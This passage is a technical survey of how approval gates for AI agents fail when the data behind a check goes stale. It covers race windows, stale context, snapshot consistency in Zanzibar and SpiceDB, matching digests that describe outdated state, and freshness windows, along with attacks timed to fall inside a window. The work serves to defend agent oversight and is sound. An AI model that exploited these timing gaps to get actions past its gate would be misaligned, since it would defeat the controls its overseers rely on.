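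With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the difference. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. Lilienthal and Hong describe the merged tools as atomic, but a gap of 0.08 seconds still leaves time for another process to change the data unless the underlying system performs both steps as one operation.

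TOCTOU-Bench counts sequences in which something could go wrong. A later study made the data actually change. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages changed in three ways while the agent was planning:

- The layout moved, so that an advertisement or a pop-up took the place of the intended button.
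- A value changed. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it.
- Something expired, such as a one-time password.

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three handled the moving layouts, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, but they failed whenever a value changed or something expired. Selecting by identity doesn't help with the ticket, where the button is right and only the price is wrong.

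Jiang and colleagues added a check to one of the agents that had failed in every case. Code in the browser records page changes while the model plans, and the check reads this record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, the check cancels the action and alerts the user. Over ten runs of each case, the share of cases with a failure fell from 100% to 0%. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left an unprotected interval of about 0.13 seconds.

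The 0% measures only whether the agent made the mistake, so an agent that cancelled every action would also score 0%. Pages often change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can cause unnecessary interruptions.

### A fresh gate and a stale agent

The agent in the ticket case acted on a price that was still in its *context*, the text that a model receives each time it runs. The context includes the task and the results of earlier tool calls. A result stays in the context after its source changes, so the agent can act on stale data even when the gate reads live state.

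A gate that reads live state can catch an action based on stale data only if its rules check the fact that changed. Suppose an agent reads that a customer paid $100, an accountant then corrects the entry to $50, and the agent proposes a $100 refund. A gate that checks only whether refunds are below $200 will allow it, even with live data.

Giving the agent a tool for fresh reads isn't enough either. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that an exact, current reading helps only if the agent requests it and acts accordingly, and it may do neither.

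*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every step was correct but the result was wrong. Two agents worked on the same live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a "canary" of one service, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of the traffic. Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B then read the faulty image and used it for the canary, and about two seconds later Agent A repaired the original service. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image.

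A gate that checked live state before each command would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake came from how A's and B's steps interleaved. The canary matched the current image when B created it, and A's repairs were needed when A made them.

Database designers usually prevent such interleavings with locks, which make other processes wait, or by cancelling and restarting one process. Both cause long delays when a process includes minutes of model reasoning. CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, puts the agents in a fixed order at launch and records what each of them reads. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system sends the later agent the new value. The later agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.

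Each tool also comes with a way to undo its effect, so that the system can correct changes that land in the wrong order. Some actions, such as sending an outside email or making a payment, have no undo, and an agent has to wait with those until all the agents before it have finished. The canary task gave these results:

| Method | Time | Canary has the right image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
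| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Cancel and restart | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

Over ten such tasks with ten trials each, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly, but Lyu and colleagues constructed every pair of tasks to conflict, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents collide in ordinary work. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. These errors matter more for a gate than the 13% does, because CoAgent's guarantee of a correct final state depends on the agents judging every notice correctly.

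### Replacing the old observation

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) present Concord, a system that repairs stale observations in an agent's context. They call an observation stale if it is still in the context but no longer matches what a new read of the same source would return. Concord links every observation to its source and version. When the source changes, Concord corrects the old text in place if the edit is small; otherwise, it removes the text and makes the agent read the source again.

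The test used 40 question-answering tasks built on local files. Each task started with a false fact in a file. After the agent had read it, the test restored the true fact, and the agent's final answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored file. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 40:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old observation | 20 | 15 | 24 |
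| Add a notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Make the agent view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord also used 46.4% fewer tokens than making the agent view the changes. The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread the file after a notice were right in 17 of 18 cases. That notice named only the file, whereas CoAgent's notices include the new value. This difference may partly explain why CoAgent's agents handled notices better, though the tasks were very different.

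The prototype earned its perfect scores under favorable conditions. It detects only edits made through its own editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's change to the file in another program. It also does not update any summary or plan that the agent has already based on the old fact. For example, Concord could correct "$100" to "$50" while the agent's notes still contain "refund the full $100".

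Correcting observations in place also makes auditing harder. An investigator who later reads the corrected context sees an agent that apparently knew about the $50 and proposed $100 anyway. A system that edits the context should keep the original text and the time of each correction.

### Reading live and keeping what was read

The gate can make its decisions repeatable by storing the result of every read, including failed ones, with the value's version, source and read time. Each decision still uses facts as recent as live evaluation allows, and an engineer can rerun it later on the stored values.

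Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* explains that OPA's log entry for a decision can include the results of calls whose answers may differ from run to run, such as web requests. If those results push the entry over the upload limit, OPA drops them and tries to send the rest. The auditor then has the decision but not the results it was based on, which is most likely to happen with rules that fetched a lot of data. A gate whose decisions must be repeatable needs to store large results separately.

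Some live systems are too large or too active to copy, but the answers to queries about them are often small. After every change to a running set of software containers, Lyu and colleagues save the output of the command that lists them. This requires one extra read per change and lets a later query retrieve the list as it stood at an earlier point. A gate could store the answers to its own queries in the same way.

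Storing versions also lets an engineer find a mixed read afterwards. Suppose the gate's record for the restart contains version 41 of the mode, RUN, and version 18 of the gripper, OPEN. If the controllers keep a history, the engineer can see that version 41 of the mode ended at 10 milliseconds and version 18 of the gripper began at 20 milliseconds, so the two were never current at the same time. The values alone wouldn't reveal this. The comparison requires the controllers' clocks to agree to within a few milliseconds, and it happens too late to stop the belt.

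Like a snapshot, this hybrid allows exact reruns and tests of new rules that use the same facts, and it keeps most of a snapshot's value for incident analysis. It can't supply facts that the gate never read. Separate decisions may also still read different facts, so two customers with identical refund requests may get different answers, and two independent gates may disagree about a restart. The second gate could use the values that the first one stored, but it would then be evaluating over a snapshot.

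## Building a snapshot and choosing how recent it must be

In the conveyor's mixed read, the gate combined RUN with OPEN, a state the station was never in, because it read each controller at a different moment. A database that keeps old values can return both values as they were at a single moment. But if that moment is too far back, the gate is again using stale data.

### Keeping several versions of each value

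Suppose one database records both facts. When a value changes, the database adds a new version with the time of the change and leaves the old one in place:

| Fact | Value | Valid from |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | RUN | before 0 ms |
| Mode | PAUSED | 10 ms |
| Gripper | CLOSED | before 0 ms |
| Gripper | OPEN | 20 ms |

To build a snapshot for time T, the database takes the newest version of each fact whose timestamp is no later than T. This gives RUN and CLOSED for T = 5 ms, PAUSED and CLOSED for T = 15 ms, and PAUSED and OPEN for T = 25 ms. No choice of T gives RUN and OPEN. Slow reads by the gate don't change the snapshot, because an operator who pauses the line adds a new version and leaves the older ones unchanged.

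*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's permission system, which at the time stored more than two trillion permission records for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system stores each version of a record in its own row, so it can evaluate a permission check as of any time for which it still has the versions. It deletes versions older than a set limit to save space.

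A consistent snapshot can still be out of date. If the gripper had been open all along, the snapshot for T = 5 ms would have held RUN and OPEN. A gate that used it at 31 ms would have restarted a line that the operator had paused 21 ms earlier.

### Facts from several databases

The restart may also depend on a production order in a separate scheduling database. Each database can supply a consistent snapshot of its own past state, but the two snapshots are consistent with each other only if "10:00:05" refers to the same moment in both.

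One solution is to use the same timestamp for every read in a check. Zanzibar stores its permissions in many separate databases, all of which run on Spanner, Google's global database system. Spanner's clocks report a range instead of a single time, for instance "between 96 and 104 ms". Brown University's course notes *MTG 5 student questions* explain that when the ranges of two writes overlap, Spanner waits until the first range has certainly passed before it processes the second write. The timestamps therefore follow the real order of the writes, which lets Zanzibar use one timestamp for the whole check.

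Another method is a coordinated cut, which uses a point in time that every source has reached. Zanzibar does this for its permission rules, which each server loads independently. Suppose three servers have loaded all rule changes up to 12, 15 and 9 seconds past the minute. A monitoring job finds the range of times that all three can serve, and each request uses a time from that range, which in this case means no later than 9 seconds past the minute. All servers then apply the same rules to a request, but the slowest server limits how recent those rules can be.

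Some sources allow neither. A web service may return only its current value, and a search index may refresh on its own schedule. A gate that depends on such sources may combine values that were never all true at the same time. This is often acceptable. A supplier's address that changes once a year is unlikely to change between two reads 20 milliseconds apart, but the mode and the gripper's state easily can.

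### Old permissions and new content

Zanzibar is designed to prevent the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access can see content added afterwards. It can happen in two ways. In the first, a system applies permission changes in the wrong order. Alice removes Bob from a folder, then Charlie moves new documents into it, and the documents inherit the folder's permissions. If a check takes account of the move but not Bob's removal, Bob can read the new documents. Spanner's ordered timestamps prevent this, because any snapshot that includes the move also includes the earlier removal.

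In the second, the system applies an old permission to new content. Here is an example with invented times, all on 5 October:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Alice removes Bob's access to a document |
| 10:00:04 | Charlie adds salary figures to the document |
| 10:00:06 | Bob opens the document |

Suppose the copy of the permissions nearest to Bob includes changes only up to 09:59:58. Bob still has access in that copy, so the check passes and he sees the salary figures. The snapshot is consistent, but it predates the removal.

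Zanzibar prevents this with a token, which Pang and colleagues call a *zookie*. When Charlie is about to save, the document service sends Zanzibar a request to check whether he may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token that encodes the time of that snapshot, here 10:00:04. The service stores the token and the new text in a single write, so the document can't end up with new text and an old token.

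When Bob opens the document, the service sends this token with the permission check. Zanzibar may use any snapshot at least as recent as the token:

time of removal < time in token ≤ time of snapshot

The snapshot must therefore include the removal, and Zanzibar denies Bob access. The nearby copy is too old for this check, so Zanzibar must fetch fresher data from the leading replica, which may be in another region.

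Always using the latest permissions would be simpler, but every check would then need slow communication between regions. With the token, only checks on content that changed very recently need it. Pang and colleagues found that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old, which a nearby copy can usually answer, were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer tokens. Over a week of measurements, the median time for checks with older tokens peaked at about 3 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile peaked at about 11.

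Zanzibar can also save work by choosing a snapshot newer than the token. It rounds evaluation times up to a whole second or ten seconds, so that many checks use the same snapshot and can share stored results. Rounding up, unlike rounding down, can't produce a snapshot older than the token, although Zanzibar may have to wait briefly if the rounded time is still in the future.

### Why an action needs a stricter rule than a document

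Suppose Alice had instead removed Bob at 10:30, with no edits to the document since 10:00:04. A check at 10:30:03 might use permissions from 10:29:55, which are recent enough to satisfy the token, so Bob could still open the document. In *Enforcing Causal Ordering in Distributed Systems*, Moshenko (2021) argues that this is acceptable because Bob could have copied the document while he had access, so he learns nothing new.

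This defence is reasonable for documents but poor for actions. A refund costs money every time, and restarting the conveyor may be harmful once the operator has withdrawn permission, even if it was allowed yesterday. Zanzibar already applies a stricter rule to edits, checking them against the latest snapshot. An action gate should normally do the same.

Tokens can still help a gate that has to use replicas. Suppose a supervisor withdraws an agent's permission to run a station at 9:00 and adds a new production order at 9:01. If the order carries a token from 9:01, no gate can approve work on it using permissions from before the withdrawal. Orders from before 9:00 carry older tokens, so they don't have this protection.

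Old snapshots can also cause false refusals. If Alice gives Bob access again but the document keeps its old token, some checks may refuse him until the change has spread. Moshenko suggests storing a new token with the document when access is granted, which requires an extra write.

### SpiceDB's four settings

SpiceDB, an open-source permission system modelled on Zanzibar, lets the application choose for each request how recent the permissions must be. Authzed's *Consistency* documents four settings:

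| Setting | Snapshot used | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `minimize_latency` | One whose data is probably already in the cache | May apply an old permission to new content |
| `at_least_as_fresh` | The token's snapshot or a newer one | The application must store tokens and send them |
| `at_exact_snapshot` | Exactly the token's snapshot | Ignores later changes and fails once SpiceDB has deleted the old versions |
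| `fully_consistent` | The latest one when the call begins | Bypasses the cache and is much slower |

With `minimize_latency`, Bob might see the salary figures. Either `at_least_as_fresh` or `at_exact_snapshot` with the 10:00:04 token would stop him. But if Alice restored his access at 10:05, `at_exact_snapshot` would keep refusing him as long as the application sent the same token. It would also keep allowing anyone who lost access after 10:00:04, which makes it a bad choice for authorizing actions. Authzed recommends it only for paging through a long list of results, where a changing snapshot could make entries appear twice or disappear.

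SpiceDB defaults to `fully_consistent` for writes but `minimize_latency` for permission checks. A team that never chooses a setting therefore runs its permission checks with `minimize_latency`, which can produce the new enemy problem.

Authzed advises applications to store a new token when someone's access changes, as well as when the content changes. If the application does this, Alice's removal of Bob at 10:30 produces a new token, and the next check must take the removal into account. This closes the gap that Moshenko was willing to accept.

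Even with `fully_consistent`, SpiceDB evaluates a snapshot fixed when the call begins and ignores anything written later. If a check starts at 0 ms, an administrator revokes the permission at 3 ms and the answer arrives at 8 ms, the answer can still be "allow". The setting removes the delay caused by caches and replicas, but the interval after the snapshot is fixed remains unprotected.

### What agent designs put in a snapshot

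Zanzibar and SpiceDB take snapshots of permissions, but an agent's action may also depend on the condition of other agents, the version of a design or the stock in a warehouse. Three designs cover these wider sets of facts. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) deals with agents that delegate work to one another, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) with agents that change engineering designs, and *Context Lake* (Jiang, 2026) with many agents that share the same data.

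| Design | What the snapshot holds | How recent it must be | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-ZTA | Chain of delegation, policy version and required security records | Each record has a maximum age | Specification, no implementation |
| Industrial frozen context | Versions of objects, rules and capabilities, what was observed, and what would invalidate the decision | Facts checked again before the decision takes effect | Selected parts prototyped |
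| Context Lake | All shared state that affects decisions, held in one system | Less than a fixed time Δ between retrieval and decision | Position paper |

Agent-ZTA lists the facts a decision needs and the sources that may supply them. Suppose a user delegates a task to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which delegates to C. C tries to write to a file, and the policy makes this depend on A's security condition. The gate refuses the write if a monitor reports that A's condition has deteriorated, or if A's record is missing, unverifiable or too old, even if C's own credentials are still valid. C may still read the file, because the policy doesn't make reading depend on A.

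Maximum ages don't ensure that the records are consistent with each other. With a five-second limit, a gate could accept a mode from four seconds ago and a gripper position from one second ago, and so get another mixed read. Khan and Syed explicitly assume no consistent global state.

In engineering, facts can be inconsistent with one another even when each is the latest available. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe an agent that changes a battery cooling plate from eight channels to twelve. A simulation then has to show that the new plate cools well enough. The simulation uses a mesh, which divides the shape into small cells. If the agent doesn't build a new mesh, the newest one in the database still describes the eight-channel plate. The simulation can then run normally and produce a report that looks fine but describes the wrong design. A shared timestamp wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The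 snapshot has to record which version of the shape the mesh was built from and which mesh the report was based on.

If a required fact can't be read, this design holds the action or marks the decision as unresolved. The prototypes made no hazardous changes in 29 closed test cases, but Wang and colleagues caution that this result measures agreement with their specification, not the probability of safety. In another test, the software that translated a tool's output reported a match even though the available data already contained a contrary fact, so saving that report in a snapshot would have preserved the mistake.

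Context Lake would keep all shared state in one system. In Jiang's warehouse example, a restocking agent finds that a returned item is defective, and the shared count of available items drops from two to one. Fifty milliseconds after the first report, a shipping agent that needs two items sees the new count and asks for approval to split the order. With separate copies of the count, the shipping agent might have promised both items.

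Jiang also offers a proof that combining independent systems can't give this guarantee. The proof covers systems that each control when a change becomes visible, with no way for anything outside the system to delay it. One system may then show a change before another shows the related change. Reading both as of the same time would require a shared timeline, and Jiang argues that this would turn them into append-only logs, so they would no longer be the same kinds of system.

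Engineers should take this as a warning about caches and search indexes, but it doesn't show that a company needs to move everything into one product. Zanzibar gets consistent snapshots across many databases because Spanner gives them common timestamps and keeps old versions. Jiang could count all of Spanner as one system, but then the choice between one system and several depends mostly on where one draws the boundary. (Jiang works at Tacnode, which is building a Context Lake.)

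Jiang's requirements also don't rule out a mixed read when a gate reads from the single system. Jiang accepts several standard database guarantees, including "read committed", under which two successive reads can return values from different moments.

Some facts can't be recorded in a database. A returned item in the warehouse was already defective, but the shared count still included it, so the agents agreed on the wrong number.

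### Matching digests and an outdated snapshot

A gate can confirm that two records match without confirming that either matches the actual state of the world. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) presents a working research prototype that illustrates this. An approval service reviews one exact request and signs a short-lived, single-use pass. The pass contains hashes, or *digests*, of the policy and the state behind the approval, and a counter that should go up when permission is revoked. Before releasing the request, the gate compares these with a snapshot in its own database. The agent can't supply its own values for this comparison.

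Suppose the service and the gate both hold the digest of "RUN, OPEN" when the operator pauses the line. The digests still match until someone updates the gate's snapshot, so the gate releases RESUME. Comparing digests can catch a pass based on a different state from the one in the gate's database, but it can't show that the database is up to date.

ZeroGate has no automatic way to keep the two snapshots synchronized. In its test on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the state digest covered the configuration of the storage service, not the stored files or the current permissions. All 4,800 file writes succeeded, and the stored bytes matched the approved ones. This is good evidence that the gate released the requests the service had approved, but it is little evidence of whether the facts behind the approvals were still true.

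Early approval also gives those facts more time to change. With one worker, getting the pass in advance cut the 95th-percentile time for the final authorization step from 25.0 to 11.4 milliseconds. But the average time from the start of preparation to verification of the finished write rose from about 53 milliseconds to 4.3 seconds, because finished passes waited for the rest of their batch.

Better digests can't solve this for a gate that is cut off from the source. If an administrator revokes a permission on a remote server and the change hasn't reached the gate, the gate has the same information it would have if the permission were still in force, so it has to give the same answer. Wang concludes that an isolated gate must accept the risk of stale facts, refuse while it is disconnected, or rely on a separate guarantee about how long changes can take to reach it.

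### Finding the entries that missed an update

A gate that can still communicate can do better if its copy of the data can detect missed updates. *Skybridge* (Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in production at Meta that does this for TAO, a cache with copies of social-media data in many regions. The system is meant to make every change visible everywhere within two seconds.

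TAO receives database changes in order, along with regular time signals. A signal for time W means TAO has processed every change before W, so it can measure how far behind it is, but it can't identify which entries are affected by the delay.

Suppose the time is 100 seconds and TAO has all changes up to 95. To meet the two-second limit, it needs all changes up to 98. An entry last written at 40 seconds is probably still correct, but somebody may have changed it between 95 and 98. Reloading every such entry would overload the main database, even though almost none have changed.

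Skybridge sends a much smaller stream of information by a separate route. The stream contains only the name of each changed entry and the time of the change, not the new value. TAO can then check whether an entry changed between 95 and 98. If it didn't, TAO uses its copy; otherwise, it fetches the new value from a more current source.

Skybridge can safely answer "no recent changes" only if it has received every change in that interval. Before writing to the database, each server therefore obtains a lease, a time-limited registration for the part of the data it will change. During the lease, the server must report all its writes for each short interval. If a report is missing, Skybridge reports that its information is incomplete, and TAO fetches the value again. Skybridge can therefore lose data without causing a wrong answer, as long as it detects the loss.

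Lyerly and colleagues tested this for seven days by taking a sample of real writes, waiting two seconds after each one and then reading the entry in every region:

| Type of read | Up to date after 2 s | Out of date, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Without Skybridge | 99.993% | 70 |
| With Skybridge, normal read | 99.9993% | 7 |
| With Skybridge, fail-closed read | 99.99998% | 0.2 |

Skybridge needed 0.54% as many servers as TAO. The last two rows differ because of overload. When too many entries need checking, a normal read returns whatever is in the cache, while a fail-closed read returns an error. Normal reads make sense for social media because a slightly old post is usually better than nothing. An action gate should use fail-closed reads for everything except stop commands.

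Skybridge normally keeps a record of only the last 93 to 109 seconds of changes. Of the normal reads that returned an unproven value, 95.9% occurred when part of the cache had fallen further behind than Skybridge could cover. Meta's clocks can also differ by hundreds of milliseconds, but Skybridge allows a margin of only 50 milliseconds. When the lease system is overloaded, TAO lets writes go ahead without leases, so Skybridge may not track those writes.

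An application that needs a stronger guarantee can wait two seconds before making a fail-closed read. Apart from the weaknesses just described, the result includes every change made before the wait began. For the conveyor, this would catch any pause made before RESUME arrived, but every restart would take two seconds longer. Skybridge limits the age of each entry separately, so the mode and gripper entries could still come from different moments.

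## Setting a freshness window

A gate that can't always read the latest value needs a limit on how old a value may be. This limit is usually a freshness window, such as "no older than five seconds". The designer has to specify whether the window applies to the age of the observation, the snapshot or the decision.

### Three ages behind one decision

Suppose the conveyor may restart only if its motor is cool enough, and a sensor reports the motor's temperature to the shared store. The times are invented:

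| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Sensor measures the temperature |
| 10:00:30 | Gate copies the value from the store into a snapshot |
| 10:00:40 | Gate allows the restart |
| 10:00:42 | Conveyor starts |

When the belt starts, the decision is 2 seconds old, the snapshot is 12 seconds old, and the observation (the sensor's measurement) is 42 seconds old. A five-second window would allow this restart if measured from the decision and block it if measured from the observation.

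A new decision can also rest on an old observation. If the sensor fails at 10:00:01 and the gate takes a fresh snapshot and decides again at 10:05:00, the temperature in that snapshot is five minutes old. To detect this, the gate needs the time of the measurement along with the value. If the source doesn't supply it, the gate has only the arrival time, which may be much later than the measurement.

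The observation's age usually matters most, because the gate can miss any change after the measurement. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) count an approval's age from the observation, so the age includes the time a model takes to reach its verdict. D'Agati and colleagues start counting at the planner's decision. Their freshness window limits the time from that decision to validation, and a separate deadline limits the time to release. A planner that decides on an old value therefore still gets the full window. Their gate compensates by rereading the store, which helps only if the store has the current value.

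### Clocks that disagree

The gate often has to calculate an age from two clocks, its own and the one that stamped the value. D'Agati and colleagues correct for the difference by accepting a value only if

measured age ≤ limit − largest clock offset

Suppose the limit is 5 seconds and the clocks never differ by more than 0.1 seconds. A value with a measured age of 4.95 seconds might be 5.05 seconds old, so the gate accepts measured ages only up to 4.9 seconds. If the clocks differ in the other direction, a value that is actually 4.85 seconds old appears to be 4.95 seconds old, and the gate refuses it unnecessarily. This matters little with a 5-second limit, but with a 0.2-second limit the gate could refuse almost everything.

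The correction is only as good as the assumed largest offset, which the gate can't verify. D'Agati and colleagues' store rejects timestamps too far in the future, but this catches only some bad clocks. If a sensor's clock runs ten seconds fast, a value that is twelve seconds old appears to be two seconds old. It passes the freshness test, and the store's check doesn't catch it because its timestamp is not in the future.

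D'Agati and colleagues assumed no clock offset in their experiments and measured the clocks afterwards. One machine was within 4 milliseconds of public time servers and another within about 55, although the second measurement was uncertain by about as much. Such errors hardly matter for their windows of one to five seconds, but would matter for a window of 100 milliseconds.

An action can pass the age test and then exceed its limit before release, so a gate that must guarantee the age at release has to subtract a margin from the limit for that delay too. The window also has to be longer than the normal delivery time, or the gate blocks ordinary work. When D'Agati and colleagues slowed the network until messages took longer than the window, the gate rejected valid commands because they were too old on arrival.

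### The chance that something has changed

One way to choose a window is to set an acceptable chance of missing a change. Suppose relevant changes occur independently of each other at a constant average rate λ. Divide the age a into n short intervals. Each has a chance of about λa/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − λa/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λa). The chance of at least one change is therefore

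P(at least one change within age a) = 1 − exp(−λa)

With one relevant change an hour on average, the formula gives:

| Age of the observation | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 0.1% |
| 60 seconds | 1.7% |
| 5 minutes | 8.0% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

The window for a target chance p is the age a = −ln(1 − p)/λ. A target of 0.1% gives about 3.6 seconds. That is short for an agent whose planner needs a second to produce a proposal, and a request that waits for a person's approval will usually exceed it.

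The rate should count only changes that affect the decision, such as the motor's temperature crossing its limit. Even a relevant change may no longer matter by the time of the action. If the line's mode switches randomly between RUN and PAUSED once an hour on average, there is a 63% chance of at least one change within an hour but only a 43% chance that the mode is different at the end of the hour. The 20-point difference is the chance that the line stopped and started again, which some plants would also want to catch.

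### Bursts and deliberate timing

The formula assumes a constant rate, but people often make many changes in a short time. Suppose operators change the line's mode 24 times a day, all in the ten minutes they spend clearing a jam. The average is still one change an hour, but during those ten minutes the rate is 144 an hour, and the mode has a 91% chance of changing within 60 seconds of an observation. A jam is also when the planner is most likely to propose a restart.

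D'Agati and colleagues found a similar effect in the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes varied products in small batches. They calculated how often an idle machine would stop being idle while a decision about it was waiting:

| When the decision is made | 1 min | 5 min | 30 min | 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment while the machine is idle | 0.13% | 0.58% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| As soon as the machine becomes idle | 14% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

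Both rows use the same machines and the same log, but a scheduler that reacts as soon as a machine is free is about a hundred times as likely to be out of date after one minute as one that decides at a random moment. The second row doesn't fit a constant rate, since 14% a minute would reach more than 99.9% in an hour, and the figure from the log is 43%. Many of the idle periods end almost immediately, while others last for hours. These percentages come from one job shop and may be very different elsewhere, but an engineer can do the same calculation with a plant's own log.

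The formula also fails when somebody deliberately times an action to fall within the window. Suppose a gate accepts permissions up to five minutes old, and an employee who has just been dismissed tells an agent to pay out a refund. The 8% in the earlier table doesn't apply, because losing the permission prompted the employee to act in those five minutes. For actions that somebody might want to abuse, the designer should assume that a change will come at the worst moment and estimate how much damage is possible before the window closes.

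### How quickly approvals expired in five simulators

Shraga and colleagues measured how often a verdict goes out of date in self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings. In the design they study, a controller proposes an adjustment and a language model approves or rejects it. The system keeps changing while the model decides.

One study used recorded runs from five simulators. A fixed program checked whether each proposed action was acceptable in the current state, then checked the same action against the state several steps later. To convert a real system's delay into steps, an engineer divides it by the length of a control step and rounds up. For example, a two-second delay with quarter-second steps gives eight steps. Step length differs across the five simulators, so eight steps is not the same delay in each.

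The study reports three measures, which are easy to confuse because each covers a different set of actions:

- *Verdict change* covers all proposed actions. It is the share for which the program's answer is different later, including actions that were unacceptable at first and became acceptable.
- *Approval expiry* covers only actions that passed the gate and were acceptable at the check. It is the share that had become unacceptable by the time of use.
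- *Use-time invalidity* covers all actions that a language model approved. It is the share that were unacceptable at the time of use, including those that the model should have rejected in the first place.

After eight steps, the rate of verdict change ranged from 5.3% in SimDex, which assigns jobs to servers, to 48.4% in DeltaIoT, which adjusts the radio links of a sensor network. In mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs its own components, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT it was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that, so shortening the window from eight steps to one would have made almost no difference on this measure. A time limit of any practical length would therefore have given DeltaIoT little protection.

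In a separate test, four language models (Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and two very small open models) judged the actions. In DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions a model approved were unacceptable eight steps later, depending on the model. These figures don't isolate the effect of the delay, because Shraga and colleagues did not separate approvals that expired from approvals that were wrong from the start. They also can't be used to rank the models, since each approved a different set of actions.

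### A validity time based on margin and volatility

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval its own time limit with what they call a Freshness-Bounded Shield. The shield looks at one number, such as the share of data packets that the network loses, and calculates

validity time = margin ÷ volatility

The *margin* is the distance between the current value and its safety limit. The *volatility* is a running average of the value's step-to-step changes, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest change and 0.9 on the previous average. The validity time has a maximum, and the volatility has a minimum so that a value that happens to stand still doesn't get an unlimited validity time.

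In DeltaIoT, packet loss must not exceed 10%. Suppose it is now 6% and has been changing by about 0.5 percentage points a step. The margin is 4 points, so the approval is valid for eight steps. At 1 point a step, the approval would be valid for only four steps, and a system that needed eight steps to act would have to use its fallback.

The table gives approval expiry after eight steps, with and without the shield. The middle columns are versions of the shield that use only one of its two inputs:

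| Simulator | No age check | Margin only | Volatility only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT (sensor network) | 24.0% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| SimTune (cloud simulator settings) | 24.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| mRUBiS (self-repairing marketplace) | 13.8% | 0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Switch (choice of image-recognition model) | 6.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SimDex (job assignment) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

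The margin alone has the best score here, 0%, but a gate that refused everything would score the same. Shraga and colleagues measured how refusals affected performance in DeltaIoT by comparing the system's average reward, where a less negative number is better. The average was −960 both without an age check and with the full shield, −1050 with the margin alone, and −1200 with a fixed time limit. The shield therefore removed the expired approvals in DeltaIoT without lowering the average reward. Nobody has measured how refusals affect performance in the other four simulators.

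The comparison puts the fixed limit at a disadvantage because every approval in this test was exactly eight steps old, so a fixed limit could only accept or refuse all of them. In a real system, where some verdicts arrive sooner than others, it could at least separate the fast ones from the slow ones.

The shield takes only a few arithmetic operations and no second model call, but it can fail when a value suddenly starts moving faster. Suppose the average change was 0.5 points a step, and packet loss has just jumped from 4% to 6%. The new average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, which gives a validity time of six steps. If packet loss keeps rising by 2 points a step, it reaches the limit in two steps. The shield would be reliable if it divided the margin by the largest possible change per step, but that maximum is often unknown, or so large that the gate would block nearly everything.

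Many facts also have no margin. The line is either in RUN mode or PAUSED, and a reading of RUN gives no warning that an operator is about to pause it. So the shield suits temperatures, loads and balances better than permissions or modes.

Shraga and colleagues also tested the shield with the fixed checking program as the approver. They have not yet tested it with a language model, so the low expiry rates do not measure how often a model gives approvals that are wrong from the start.

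### Fixed, action-specific and adaptive windows

The simplest policy sets a single age limit for observations in advance. Chang (2026), in *TRW*, describes such a policy for TRACE-RealWorld, a design for agents that plan with a predicted picture of the physical world. The policy allows an irreversible action only if it is based on an observation at most 1,800 seconds old. Chang's tests use simulated flood rescues, where an agent might send a boat through a channel that was open at the last report.

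Chang declares this number as part of the policy rather than deriving it from how fast floods change. If a channel's condition changed once an hour, the earlier formula would give a 39% chance of a change within 1,800 seconds. With one change a day, the chance would be about 2%. A half-hour window can therefore be reasonable for a bridge but dangerously long for a rising river. As a further protection, each prediction has its own validity period, which the gate requires to cover the whole planned action.

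An action-specific policy sets stricter age limits for actions that could do more harm. In another of Chang's experiments, the maximum age was 240 or 420 seconds, depending on the consequences of the action. Such limits remain easy to explain and audit. For the conveyor, a plant might accept a reading up to ten minutes old for a maintenance report but only up to two seconds old for a restart.

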